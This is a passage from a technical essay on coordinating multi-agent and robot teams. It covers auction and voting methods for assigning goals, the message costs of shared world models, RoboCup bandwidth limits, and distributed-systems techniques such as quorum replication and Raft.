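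These conditions are hard for robots with noisy sensors to meet. UT Austin Villa's players saw only what lay within a 120-degree cone, and their measurements of it were noisy. MacAlpine and colleagues point out that with perfect information, each player could have computed the mapping alone. They found that all nine players had the same mapping 36 per cent of the time during five minutes of play, or 15,000 cycles.

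The team fixed this with a vote. The players took turns broadcasting a message of at most 20 bytes containing the sender's position, the ball's position and the mapping the sender thought best. Each player kept the latest mapping from each member of the team and adopted the most common one, breaking ties in favour of the mapping with the most recent vote. With voting, the players had the same mapping 100 per cent of the time. This figure measures only agreement, since a majority of players with a poor view could still agree on a poor mapping. But the table of three agents suggests that agreeing on the second-best plan is often better than splitting between two good ones.

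### The same table at auction

The agents can also solve the table by bidding. Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms* traces the method to a 1979 working paper. In DTU Informatics' *Algolog Multi-Agent Programming Seminar 2011* (2011), Mikko Berggren Ettienne, a member of Python-DTU, describes the version the team used in the 2011 contest.

Every goal has a price, which starts at 0. A goal's net value to an agent is its benefit to that agent minus its current price. In each round, an agent that holds no goal bids for the goal with the highest net value. If that net value is v and the second-highest is w, the agent raises the price by v − w + ε, where ε is a small positive number that the designers choose. A raise of v − w would make the goal as attractive to the bidder as its second choice, and ε pushes the price slightly higher. The highest bidder holds the goal until another agent outbids it.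 If two bids are equal, the higher-numbered agent wins.

With ε = 1, the auction for the three goals runs as follows.

| Round | Bidder | Net values of goals 1, 2, 3 | Bids for | Raise | New bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | 10, 9, 3 | Goal 1 | 10 − 9 + 1 = 2 | 2 (loses to agent 2) |
| 1 | Agent 2 | 12, 6, 4 | Goal 1 | 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| 1 | Agent 3 | 8, 9, 7 | Goal 2 | 9 − 8 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
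| 2 | Agent 1 | 3, 7, 3 | Goal 2 | 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 | 7 |
| 3 | Agent 3 | 1, 2, 7 | Goal 3 | 7 − 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 |

After three rounds and five bids, every agent holds a different goal, and the total is 28, the same as in the joint computation. No agent has used another agent's benefits. Agent 1 gave up goal 1 because its price had risen to 7, without learning agent 2's benefit from it.

The auction could run for ever without ε, as Bertsekas explains. Suppose three agents all value goals 1 and 2 at 10 and goal 3 at 0. The two best goals are equally attractive, so v − w is 0 and bids don't raise the price. The agent left without a goal takes one from another agent, which then takes one from the third, and so on. With ε = 1 and one agent bidding at a time, goals 1 and 2 become expensive enough after about a dozen bids that one agent settles for goal 3. With ε = 0.1, this takes about a hundred bids.

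A large ε shortens the auction but lowers the quality of the assignment. With the original table and ε = 6, agent 2 bids 12 for goal 1 in the first round and agent 3 bids 7 for goal 2. Agent 1's net values are then −2, 2 and 3, so it takes goal 3. The auction ends after two rounds with a total of 24.

The loss can't exceed nε, where n is the number of agents. Just after a successful bid, the net value of the agent's goal is ε below that of its second choice. Other prices can only rise after that, so no other goal becomes more than ε better for the agent while it holds this one. However the agents exchanged their goals at the end of the auction, each could therefore gain at most ε in net value, and together they could gain at most nε. The three final prices add up to 20 whichever agent holds which goal, so the total benefit can't rise by more than nε either. The proof also works when there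 are more goals than agents, provided that all prices start at 0.

For three agents and ε = 1, the bound guarantees a total of at least 25. Only one row of the table reaches that total, so the auction had to find it. If all the benefits are whole numbers, an ε below 1/n guarantees the best assignment, because different totals differ by at least 1. Python-DTU's agents did not always get the best assignment. In the example run that DTU Informatics published, also with three agents and ε = 1, the auction ended with a total of 41 when 42 was possible.

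### Rounds and messages

Ettienne's algorithm builds on *A Distributed Auction Algorithm for the Assignment Problem* (Zavlanos, Spesivtsev and Pappas, 2008). An earlier parallel version of the auction kept the prices in common memory, where every agent could read them. Zavlanos and colleagues adapted it for mobile robots that have no common memory and can reach only their neighbours. Each agent keeps its own copy of the prices and the highest bidders. In every round, it sends this copy to its neighbours and adopts any higher price it receives. The auction therefore works with either common memory or messages.

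News of a bid may still be on its way during a quiet round, so the agents stop only after Δ (delta) rounds without a new bid, where Δ is the largest number of links that a message must cross between any two agents. If all three agents in the example can reach one another directly, Δ is 1. They need three rounds of bidding and one quiet round. With one message per agent in each round, that makes 12 messages.

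Suppose instead that agents 1 and 3 can each reach only agent 2, so Δ is 2. Agent 1 outbids agent 3 for goal 2 in the second round, as before, but word of the bid has to pass through agent 2. Nobody bids in the third round. Agent 3 learns of its loss in the fourth and bids for goal 3. Two quiet rounds follow, which makes six rounds and 18 messages. If the agents had stopped after the first quiet round, agents 1 and 3 would both have gone to goal 2. The stopping rule also counts quiet rounds across the whole network, which an agent at one end can't observe directly. For example, agent 1's copy of the prices doesn't change in rounds three, four or five, although agent 3 bids in round four.

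The joint computation needs fewer messages. If every agent can work out all nine benefits from a common world model, the agents need no messages beyond those used to build it. Otherwise, each agent can broadcast its own row of the table, which takes three messages in total.

Zavlanos and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to Δ × n² × (highest benefit − lowest benefit)/ε, with the last fraction rounded up. For the three agents with direct links, this expression comes to 1 × 9 × 9 = 81, far more rounds than they needed. The worst case requires agents to keep competing for the same goals and raise the price by only ε each time. To avoid long bidding wars, Bertsekas recommends running the auction several times, starting with a large ε and reducing it, so that each run provides good starting prices for the next.

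The network can also affect who gets which goal. Zavlanos and colleagues simulated up to 100 agents with random benefits between 0 and 1. They arranged the agents in a line, connected each to half of the others, or connected each to all of the others. The line was slowest. With ε = 0.1, the same benefits could lead to different assignments on different networks, because information reached the agents in a different order, which changed the order of their bids. With ε = 0.001, the effect on the total benefit almost vanished.

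### Why Python-DTU wanted both

Although Python-DTU kept its agents' world models identical in 2012, Villadsen and colleagues wanted a method of assigning goals that would work even if agents had different beliefs and, if possible, even if some agents or communication channels failed. They also wanted the method to achieve close to the highest possible total benefit, run fast enough to assign goals at every step of the game, and distribute the calculation among the agents, "resembling a true multi-agent system".

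They don't explain why a team with identical models should need such a method, but agent 3's old figure suggests a reason. In the joint computation, agent 3's false belief about agent 1 caused a collision. In the auction, agent 3 bids using only its own benefits and the prices, so its belief about agent 1's benefits has no effect, and the total is still 28.

If agent 1 misjudges its own benefit, the auction doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose agent 1 wrongly believes its benefit for goal 3 is 13. It bids for goal 3 at once, agent 2 bids for goal 1 and agent 3 for goal 2, and the auction ends with a real total of 24. The agents still go to three different goals. Common percepts can make the bids more accurate, and the auction keeps the agents on different goals when they misjudge, so it is reasonable to want both.

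Identical models are also hard to guarantee at every moment. Each of Python-DTU's agents ran its own control loop, so one agent could read the shared data structure before an update and another after it. The auction also gave the team some freedom in how agents exchanged bids. In 2011, Villadsen and colleagues had planned to pass bids round a ring of agents, with n messages in each round, before they moved to the shared structure. They could have kept the auction if they had later spread the agents over several machines.

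The auction still requires the agents to use the same names for the goals, which was easy on Mars but would have been hard in Agents Assemble before the agents had matched their coordinates. By the end, they must also agree on the prices and holders of the goals. That is much less to agree on than a whole world model, and the bidding itself produces the agreement as long as the network stays connected. An agent that misses a price in one round can receive it in the next, because each message contains all the prices its sender knows. The joint computation has no step for resending a row of the table if an agent misses it.

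Later work on robot teams has kept this approach. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presented two auction algorithms for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended one of them so that agents can bid on behalf of others, which allows anything from full decentralisation to full human control. However, the guarantees depend on the network. *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (2019) examined an asynchronous version of the same algorithm under realistic network conditions and found that it did not behave as the theory predicted.

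### Agreements fixed in advance

Both methods depend on decisions the designers made before the agents started, including the agents' numbers, a rule for ties, a way of calculating benefits and, for the auction, a value for ε. At the extreme, designers can fix the whole assignment in advance, so that agent 1 always takes goal 1, agent 2 goal 2 and agent 3 goal 3. In the example, this gives 23, compared with 21 when each agent followed its own preference or when one of them planned with an old figure. A fixed assignment requires no messages and no common model, but if agent 2 breaks down, no other agent takes over goal 2.

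In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) looked for a more flexible approach for teams that can talk freely at some times and hardly at all at others. Footballers can discuss anything before the match or at half-time. But in the simulated football of the 1990s, all 22 players shared one slow and unreliable channel during play, so a player that waited for a reply before acting could delay its team.

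They called their solution a "locker-room agreement", a set of rules that the team adopts while it can communicate freely and that every player remembers identically. It defines roles, such as midfielder, and formations made up of roles. It also specifies the starting formation, who has which role at first, and when to change formation. For instance, a team might switch to a more attacking formation when it is losing late in the game. Players can exchange roles within a formation.

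The agreement can also contain set-plays, Stone and Veloso's term for complete plans for common situations. Each set-play has a condition that starts it, a role for each participating player, and a condition under which that player returns to normal play. At a corner kick, the players can take up their positions and begin a sequence of passes without discussing it, because they recognise the situation and know the plan.

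Such agreements can replace negotiation about rules and plans, but not information about the current state of the game. All the players may know that a certain event should trigger a new formation, but some may not have seen the event. Stone and Veloso acknowledge that, during play, the only guarantee is that each player knows its own current role. Players may disagree about which formation the team is using and who fills the other roles, so Stone and Veloso designed the players' behaviour to get gradually worse, rather than fail outright, when these beliefs are wrong. Their team reached the semi-finals of RoboCup-97, a competition of 29 teams, so the approach was at least workable, though the result doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement.

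When the channel allows it, players can broadcast their roles and the formation they believe the team is using, so that their beliefs match again. If two players report different formations with equally recent times, the others decide whose report to accept by an order of precedence among the roles, which Stone (1998) adds to the agreement.

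## What does it cost to keep all the models identical?

A locker-room agreement uses no bandwidth during play, but sharing facts about the current state of the game does. The models stay identical only if every new fact reaches every agent.

### Counting messages

In TUB, the contest team from Berlin, each of the n agents sends two messages per step to each of its n − 1 teammates, one with its percepts and one with its decision. Ahlbrecht and colleagues give the total as 2n(n − 1) messages per step, which is 40 for 5 agents, 1,512 for 28 and 19,800 for 100.

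With a common store, each agent can write its percepts and its decision as a single entry, so a hundred agents make 100 writes instead of sending 19,800 messages. This comparison overstates the store's advantage, because the agents could also have put both items in one message, which would halve the number of messages. The other agents also have to read each entry. If 100 agents each read 99 entries, that makes 9,900 reads.

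| Agents | Separate messages, 2n(n − 1) | Combined messages, n(n − 1) | Writes to a common store, n | Reads if every agent reads every other agent's entry, n(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 28 | 1,512 | 756 | 28 | 756 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |

The store's main advantage is that agents can leave entries unread until they need them. An agent that keeps its own model has to process every message, or its model becomes out of date.

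TUB's arrangement for zones needed far fewer messages. Each free agent reported to one extra agent and received a position in return, which takes at most 2n messages, or 56 for 28 agents. Only the extra agent knew the whole zone. The large numbers in the table therefore come from trying to keep all the models identical, and a team with a more modest aim can avoid them.

### Four ways to send less

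An agent can batch several reports into one message, but this saves only the overhead, because the content stays the same size. With UDP, a simple internet protocol that robot teams often use, each message normally carries 28 bytes of headers, so two 30-byte reports take 116 bytes separately and 88 together. Batching can also cause delays. An agent that needs its teammates' percepts before it decides can't send its decision with its own percepts. It has to send a second message or attach the decision to the next step's percepts, by which time its teammates have already acted.

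With multicast, the sender transmits a message once and the network delivers it to every subscriber. TUB used multicast, which reduces the transmissions per step from 1,512 to 56 for a team of 28. This saves airtime over radio, since one transmission can reach every robot in range. But it doesn't reduce the receivers' work, because each of the 28 agents still gets 54 messages per step and has to incorporate them all into its model.

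Sending only changes helps when most of the world stays the same. It worked well for the roads on LTI-USP's map, which never moved. But the agents moved all the time, and the network still had to carry the burst of new percepts at the start of a match. With this method, an agent that misses a report also can't catch it at the next step, as it could if its teammates repeated the report every time.

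Summarising usually saves the most data. A robot can report "door closed" in a few bytes instead of sending the picture that shows it. But the receivers can't check the conclusion against the picture, and the sender has information they lack. In *Communication-Aware Map Compression for Online Path-Planning* (2025), one robot, the Supporter, helps another, the Seeker, by choosing when to send parts of its map, which regions to include and how finely to describe them. The Seeker can work out these choices, so the Supporter only has to send the map content.

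### The hidden costs of common memory

Counts of writes leave out the time agents spend waiting for one another. Suppose a program is shifting a map to new coordinates, as MMD's blackboard did whenever two maps merged. An agent that reads the map during the shift will find some obstacles in the old coordinates and some in the new. Programmers commonly prevent this with a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time while the others wait.

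If each update takes 10 milliseconds and agents update one after another, 28 agents need 280 milliseconds and 100 agents need one second. That is tolerable in a contest with four-second steps, but a robot that makes 60 decisions a second has under 17 milliseconds for each, which is enough time for only one update.

Programs can avoid locks by keeping several copies of shared data. On the robots of B-Human, a football team from Bremen, threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) exchange data through triple buffers. The writer fills one block of memory, the reader uses another, and the third holds the latest finished version. B-Human's *Communication* explains that the threads never block each other and that the receiver always gets the most current version. This uses extra memory, and two threads can briefly work from different versions, because a reader that has just picked up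 one version continues with it while a newer one arrives.

AiWXX's rule that no agent acts until all have the latest percept rules out such differences, but it makes delays more frequent as the team grows. Suppose each agent is late on 1 per cent of steps, independently of the others. A team that waits for everyone is then late on about 5 per cent of steps if it has 5 agents, 25 per cent if it has 28 and 63 per cent if it has 100. SMADAS-UFSC's agents synchronised the map in 2013 while they waited for the contest server, according to Ahlbrecht and colleagues. This was a partial remedy, because at least some of the synchronisation happened when the agents could not have acted anyway.

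A store also gets slower to read as it grows, unless agents can find the new entries without going through the old ones. If 28 agents add ten entries each per step, the store holds 28,000 entries after 100 steps. If every agent rereads the whole store at each step, together they make 784,000 reads at step 100, compared with 7,840 if they read only the new entries. The more language model agents read, the more tokens (units of text) they must process. Deleting old entries keeps the store small, but somebody has to decide which ones no agent will need again.

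If the shared store fails, all the agents lose their world model. With separate copies, an agent's failure destroys only its own copy and any information it had not yet reported. A backup reduces this risk, but it must be kept up to date.

### A message budget in robot football

RoboCup's Standard Platform League, in which every team used the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, deliberately limited communication. *Multi-Agent Coordination for a Partially Observable and Dynamic Robot Soccer Environment* (Affinita, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the limits tightened. Each robot could originally send five packets a second. Between 2019 and 2022, the league cut each team's allowance by 84 per cent, to 1,200 packets per match. In 2023 it kept that total but raised the number of players from five to seven, which left each robot one message every seven seconds in a 20-minute game.

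RoboCup's (2024) draft of the league's last rule book, for the 2025 season, kept the allowance of 1,200 packets and limited each to 128 bytes of content. Robots had to broadcast their messages, and a team that went over the limit had its goals set to zero. RoboCup also announced in the draft that the allowance would fall further.

Instead, the message budget rose tenfold when the league merged with another to form the Humanoid Soccer League, which first played in 2026. RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) set a budget of 12,000 messages per game of up to 512 bytes each, so that teams from the other league could get used to having a limit. That is 40 times the old allowance in total bytes. In July 2026, RoboCup's *GameController and message limit* (2026) reminded teams that the penalty applies whatever the reason for exceeding the limit.

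Even 12,000 messages would not last long if the robots had to keep their models identical at every moment. B-Human's robots run at 60 frames a second. If each player broadcast once per frame, a team of five would use up the budget in 40 seconds, and a team of eleven in about 18.

B-Human, a team run by the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, won all seven of its games at RoboCup 2022 by a combined 48 goals to 0 with little communication. *B-Human 2022* (Röfer, Laue et al., 2023) describes a new way of playing that involved more passing and fewer messages. The new behaviour probably contributed more to the wins than sending fewer messages did, but the message limit clearly didn't prevent cooperation.

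In 2023 the league held a side competition for sending as few bytes as possible. B-Human came second in it and won the football competition. B-Human's *Data Minimization Challenge* explains that the team sent as many messages as before, typically 1,170 per game, but made each one smaller. It removed everything that the receivers didn't use. It also stopped sending the positions of robots a player had seen, because the messages were so far apart that these positions were soon out of date. For each remaining value, it specified a range and a number of bits. A position along a nine-metre field, for example, needs only 10 bits to be accurate to within a centimetre, whereas an ordinary decimal number in a program takes 32. The usual message shrank to 34 bytes, and each robot sent 3.9 bytes a second on average.

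Keeping the models identical can make them less accurate, as well as using bandwidth. Rounding is a problem when robots each compute the same plan separately, because the sender has its unrounded position while its teammates have the rounded one, and a small difference can change a close decision. B-Human's robots therefore compress and decompress their own data before using them in such calculations. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) explains that when players divide up the positions on the field, each one also uses the location it last reported for itself, even though it has a better estimate. A robot that has walked at 20 centimetres a second for seven seconds since its last message is 1.4 metres from that location. But its teammates use the same outdated location, so they all arrive at the same assignment unless a message gets lost.

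Affinita and colleagues handled the gaps between messages differently, by having robots predict what their teammates are doing until the next message arrives. Each robot then works out roles for the whole team. They call the resulting models "probabilistically identical", but this overstates the similarity. A robot updates its own part of the model from its sensors, while its teammates predict that part from old messages, so the models can diverge. The approach still helped in simulated matches totalling 60 minutes, where robots that sent messages when something important happened spent less time in duplicate roles than robots that sent them at a fixed rate.

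Joint calculations also take computing time. For UT Austin Villa, checking every assignment of ten field players took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Before its first match with eleven robots a side, the team therefore switched to the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, which takes well under a millisecond.

B-Human used the larger message budget of 2026 mainly to update more often, and its *Change Log 2026* (2026) records a return to sending at regular intervals. In 2025, the robots were still rationing their messages according to a schedule. Before that year, they fell silent for 15 to 30 seconds after exceeding the schedule, but in 2025 they began sending messages less often instead.

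The robots still don't tell one another about opponents, and each tracks only those it has recently seen. They also combine teammates' reports with their own sightings of those teammates, partly because Hasselbring and colleagues think the limit could fall again and partly because competition networks often fail. Each player uses its own belief to decide who goes to the ball, and the designers have tuned the rules so that two players are more likely to chase it than none. The team, which won every football competition it entered in 2026, keeps its models identical only where a joint calculation needs them to be, even after a tenfold increase in its allowance.

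### Raw data or a finished map

Football robots know the field in advance, but robots that explore unknown places also have to build the map while working out where they are, a task usually called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The raw data for the map are much larger than 34 bytes. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) reports a field test with three robots on terrain made to resemble Mars. Each link between two robots carried 5 to 20 megabits a second, with delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds, and connections tended to fail once the robots were about 40 metres apart.

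The researchers recorded the robots' sensor data and later ran the mapping software on one computer, with no limit on traffic, to measure how much data it would have sent. The robots' links could have carried all of it at first, but not later. LTI-USP's traffic, by contrast, fell as the maps filled up. Its agents could match places by their identifiers, but these robots had to find out where their maps overlapped. They compared short descriptions of laser scans and, whenever two looked alike, exchanged detailed 3D data to check. The more ground they had covered, the more possible matches they found. The software can cap the number of matches it checks and choose those most likely to improve the map. The default settings also let through many false matches, so a better-tuned system would have sent less.

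Robots that agree on coordinates at the start avoid much of this. *Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaborative Exploration for Indoor and Outdoor 3D Environments* (2026) simulates robots exploring collapsed buildings. The robots group the cells of their detailed maps into clusters about a metre apart, and share each cluster's position, the direction its surface faces, whether a robot has fully scanned it and what kind of robot can cross it. Once a second, each robot publishes only the clusters and connections that have changed. With three existing methods of dividing up the work, adapted to use this map, the updates averaged about 0.8 to 1.2 kilobytes a second per robot, far below the roughly 600 kilobytes a second that the slowest of the Mars links could carry.

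*From Raw Data to Shared 3D Semantics* (Xue, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared compact updates with raw data in simulations where robots searched an unknown space for objects and carried them to a depot. One team broadcast raw sensor data at regular intervals. The other sent outlines of obstacles, a sparse set of 3D points and a list of objects, and only when something relevant had changed.

| | Raw data | Compact updates |
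|---|---|---|
| Four robots, total sent | 205.2 megabits | 5.4 megabits |
| Four robots, steps to finish | 370 | 324 |
| Six robots, total sent | 858.6 megabits | 4.0 megabits |
| Six robots, steps to finish | 1,054 | 281 |

When the robots broadcast raw data, adding two more made the team almost three times slower, which Xue and colleagues attribute to congestion on the shared channel. The broadcast totals for six robots differ by a factor of more than 200, partly because the raw-data team broadcast for nearly four times as long. Per step, they differ by a factor of about 57.

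Compression can't account for all of that either. A full compact update takes roughly 0.12 megabits, so the 4.0 megabits that six robots sent over 281 steps are enough for only about thirty updates. The robots also saved a lot by transmitting less often. Since the experiment changed both what the robots sent and when they sent it, it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The compact team also gave up identical detailed maps. Its robots share enough to avoid obstacles and divide up the objects, and navigate mainly by their own sensors.

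Communication is especially slow underwater, so designers may share map data in only one direction. In *Above and Below* (2026), underwater robots send sonar data to a surface vessel, which builds the joint map and never sends its own laser scans down. The robots send only the coordinates of pixels where the sonar has hit something, using 8 bytes for each. If an image uses one byte per pixel, this saves space as long as fewer than one pixel in eight is a hit. The robots save more space by describing groups of neighbouring hits as rectangles.

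### What cars can tell each other

Cars can share what they perceive by sending raw sensor data, finished detections such as "pedestrian at this position", or intermediate features, which are the numbers a neural network computes while turning sensor data into detections.

Invented but plausible figures show the difference in size. Suppose a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, records 100,000 points ten times a second. At 16 bytes per point, the raw data come to 128 megabits a second. A list of 30 detected objects, at 40 bytes each, takes about 0.1 megabits a second. Intermediate features can be larger than the raw data. If the network divides the surroundings into a 200-by-100 grid and stores 64 four-byte numbers for each cell, sending the grid takes 410 megabits a second. Compressing it to two one-byte numbers per cell reduces this to 3.2 megabits a second.

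The detections are tiny, but they leave out anything the sender could not identify confidently. Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian half hidden between parked vans, each from a different side. Each car's lidar picks up eight points on the pedestrian, too few for its network to report a person, so neither car has a detection to send. If the cars pool their raw points, one network gets all sixteen and may recognise the pedestrian. Features can also carry such weak evidence if the compression preserves it and the receiving car's network can interpret them. Cars of different makes may not have compatible networks, but they can exchange detections once they agree on a format.

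At every level, the receiving car needs the sender's position and the time of its measurements. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a perfect copy of its sensor data is slightly out of date when it arrives.

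## What changes when the agents run on separate machines?

Agents that run inside one program can share a model by referring to it. A reference is a memory address, such as "the list that starts at cell 5,000". If the three explorers from the map example run in one program, they can all use that address because the program has a single set of numbered cells. On another machine, the same number refers to a different cell, which might hold unrelated data or nothing.

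An agent on another machine can request the contents of the list or keep its own copy and receive updates, but both require messages. Programmers can hide these messages behind commands that look like ordinary reads and writes, as they did on the Ground Surveillance Robot. This gives agents on a network something that resembles shared memory, although it behaves differently from real memory.

### What a network can't hide

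In the early 1990s, many software designers hoped that programmers could write a program first and decide later which parts would run on which machine. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) argued that this would fail because local and remote operations differ in latency, memory access, partial failure and concurrency.

Latency is the delay before an operation finishes. Waldo and colleagues estimated that a remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. If an agent looks up 5,000 map entries to plan a route, at 100 nanoseconds each, the lookups take half a millisecond in local memory. By that estimate, they would take 5 to 50 seconds if the agent requested the entries one by one from another machine, and it would have missed the four-second deadline in the programming contest. Designers can reduce the delay by keeping copies nearby or requesting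 many entries at once, and faster hardware may help too. Waldo and colleagues therefore considered latency the most obvious difference but the least fundamental.

Software can also hide the difference in memory access by replacing every address with a reference that works across machines. This is safe only if the software controls all access to memory. If programmers can still use ordinary addresses, one of them will eventually send an address to a machine where it is meaningless.

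Running agents on separate machines makes it harder to hide partial failure from them, where one machine or link fails while the rest carry on. When a single computer crashes, everything on it stops together. But suppose a disabled vehicle asks another machine over a network to send a repairer and gets no reply. The request may have got lost, the other machine may have crashed, or it may have sent a repairer and only the reply got lost. The vehicle can't tell which of these happened, so if it asks again, two repairers may come.

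Waldo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program puts jobs in a queue and retries whenever a request times out. Some jobs then run more than once. A better-built queue can't fix this, because two identical requests might be separate jobs. The programmer has to change the message format to give each request its own number, so that the queue can recognise a repeat.

Sun's network file system, NFS, shows the problem with keeping a local interface and ignoring partial failure. Programs opened and read remote files with the same commands as local ones. Administrators could let failures show up as errors, which programs often weren't prepared for and which could corrupt their files, or they could make programs wait until the server came back. Most chose waiting, so one crashed server froze many workstations. A robot that had to wait like this each time it read a shared map would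 stop moving whenever the map's machine went down.

Threads running at the same time on one machine can interfere with each other, but they share an operating system that can put their operations in order. Machines on a network share nothing comparable, so two reports can reach different agents in different orders.

Agents can still share a model across a network, but each agent's program needs to allow for an out-of-date answer or no answer at all, neither of which a local list ever produces.

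### Two styles that mirror each other

Sixteen years earlier, in *On the Duality of Operating System Structures*, Lauer and Needham (1978) had argued that neither shared data nor messages was inherently better. They compared operating systems in which a few long-lived processes exchange messages with systems in which many small processes change shared data under locks, and found that each part of one design has a counterpart in the other. For the explorers' map, the parts correspond as follows.

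| With messages | With shared data |
|---|---|
| One process owns the map and handles one request at a time | A lock on the map admits one agent at a time |
| An agent sends a request and waits for the reply | An agent calls a procedure and waits for the result |
| Requests wait in a queue | Agents wait in a queue for the lock |
| The map's owner sends a reply | The procedure returns |

Switching between a shared map protected by a lock and a map whose owner handles messages leaves the program's logic unchanged. It need not change the speed either, because agents can wait as long for the owner as for the lock. Lauer and Needham concluded that the choice should depend on the underlying machine, since some machines handle messages more efficiently than locks and procedure calls, and others do the reverse.

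The one real example comes from the Cambridge CAP computer, where a process managed the system's internal file names and other processes sent it messages. The messages turned out to be rather slow, so the programmers built the same code into each process as a procedure, with hardly any changes to its text. That so little had to change supports the claim about logic. The example also shows that messages and procedure calls can differ in speed on an actual machine, which fits the conclusion about what should decide between them.

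The argument has limits, some of which Lauer and Needham state themselves. It covers only programs written in one of two strict styles, and they compare their models to frictionless surfaces in physics. They also assert without proof that the basic operations of both styles can be equally fast. For agents on separate machines, the more important limit is that even the message-based design relied on common memory, because a message held a small amount of data and a pointer to anything larger. Across a network, the sender has to transmit the whole contents. Their models also leave out lost messages and machines that fail while others keep running.

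So the duality holds within one computer, where Python-DTU and the 2013 contest teams ran their agents. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because by Lauer and Needham's own reasoning the choice should depend heavily on what the underlying machine provides, and a network provides messages but no common memory.

### Building memory out of messages

Agents on a network can imitate shared memory quite closely. *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems*, first presented by Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev in 1990, gives a protocol for this that survives crashes. In its simplest form, one agent may write a given entry and every agent may read it.

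Suppose five machines each keep a replica of the entry for road 4–6. Each replica stores a value and a version number, and all five hold "open" at version 1. The writer now has to record that the road is closed.

1. It raises the version number to 2 and sends "closed, 2" to all five replicas, including its own.
2. Each replica that receives the message adopts the new value, because 2 is higher than 1, and sends a confirmation.
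3. After three confirmations, the writer treats the write as finished. It doesn't wait for the other two replicas, which may have crashed.

A reader then requests the value from all five replicas and waits for any three replies. In the worst case, two of those replies come from the two replicas that missed the write.

| Replica | Holds after the write | Among the first three to answer the reader |
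|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed, 2 | No |
| 2 | closed, 2 | No |
| 3 | closed, 2 | Yes |
| 4 | open, 1 | Yes |
| 5 | open, 1 | Yes |

The reader takes the answer with the highest number, so it learns that the road is closed. This always works because three of the five replicas confirmed the write and three answered the read, so at least one must have done both.

Before the reader uses the value, it sends "closed, 2" to all the replicas and again waits for three confirmations. This step matters when a read overlaps with a write. Suppose the writer's message has reached only replica 1. One reader gets replies from replicas 1, 2 and 3 and reads the road as closed. A second reader, starting later, gets replies from 3, 4 and 5 and reads it as open. The road seems to have reopened, although no agent reported that. With the extra step, the first reader puts the new value on three replicas before it finishes,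 so the second reader will find it.

A write takes one round trip and at most 2n messages for n replicas, and a read takes two round trips and at most 4n messages. With five replicas, a write takes at most 10 messages and a read at most 20. If each message took 100 to 400 milliseconds, as on the radio links in the Mars-like field test, a write would take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and a read 0.4 to 1.6 seconds.

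Three replicas tolerate one crash, five tolerate two, and seven tolerate three, because a majority must still be left to answer. A sixth replica doesn't increase the number of crashes tolerated, since a majority of six is four. An agent that loses contact with a majority can't finish any read or write, but Attiya and colleagues prove that it never returns a wrong value.

They also show that a large class of shared-memory algorithms can run on a network this way without redesign, as long as a majority of machines stay up and connected. Designers can then think in terms of shared memory even if the agents only exchange messages. But simulating shared memory takes many messages if a team wants identical models. Suppose 28 agents each update one entry and read the entire model at every step. Even if a single request covers all the entries, the writes take up to 1,568 messages and the reads up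 to 3,136. Broadcasting every report takes only 756, because the sender doesn't find out whether its report has arrived and the receivers may briefly have different models.

### Agreeing on an order

Even with perfect shared memory, two agents can take the same goal if they can only read and write. Agents 1 and 2 might both read that goal 3 is free, then both write that they have taken it. All the agents need to agree on a single order of events to determine whose claim came first.

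In a replicated state machine, every replica starts in the same state, receives the same commands in the same order and processes them with the same deterministic program, so every replica ends in the same state. If command 41 is "agent 2 claims goal 3" and command 42 is "agent 1 claims goal 3", every replica assigns goal 3 to agent 2 and rejects agent 1's claim.

Agreeing on how to number the commands takes the most communication. In Raft, a widely used protocol, the machines elect a leader that numbers the commands. Suppose there are five machines, and an agent on a machine other than the leader makes a claim. The agent sends the claim to the leader (one message), which gives it the next number and sends it to the other machines (four messages). They store it and confirm (four more). The claim is final once two have confirmed, because three of the five machines, including the leader, then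 hold it. The leader then tells the others that the claim is final (four more). That makes 13 messages, although the leader can attach the last four to its next command. The agent waits for two round trips, one between itself and the leader and one between the leader and the other machines.

Every command has to pass through the leader, and if the leader crashes, no claim can succeed until a majority has elected another. Still, *SwarmRaft* (2025) adapts Raft for drones that check one another's position estimates when satellite navigation fails, and describes its leader-based design as light enough for the drones' limited computers. *DiRAC* (2025), which concerns robot swarms, notes that protocols like Raft typically put consistency ahead of availability.

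Numbered commands can also prevent the failure in which agent 3 used an old figure in the joint computation and collided with agent 1. If the agents agree to compute each plan from the state after a particular command, say number 41, an agent that has received only 40 commands waits for the last one. It may start late, but it won't follow a different plan from the others.

Copies of a program that receive the same inputs in the same order are sure to keep identical data only if the program is deterministic. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a language model agent's output is a sample from a probability distribution. Two copies can therefore choose different actions from the same inputs. A team can still keep its data identical if one copy chooses the action and the ordered list of inputs records that choice.

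### When the network splits

Five robots are exploring a mine, and each has a replica of the map. A rockfall blocks the radio signal and cuts off robots 1, 2 and 3 in the north from robots 4 and 5 in the south. Robot 4 finds that tunnel 7 has flooded and tries to record this. Soon afterwards, robot 1 looks up tunnel 7, which its replica still lists as dry.

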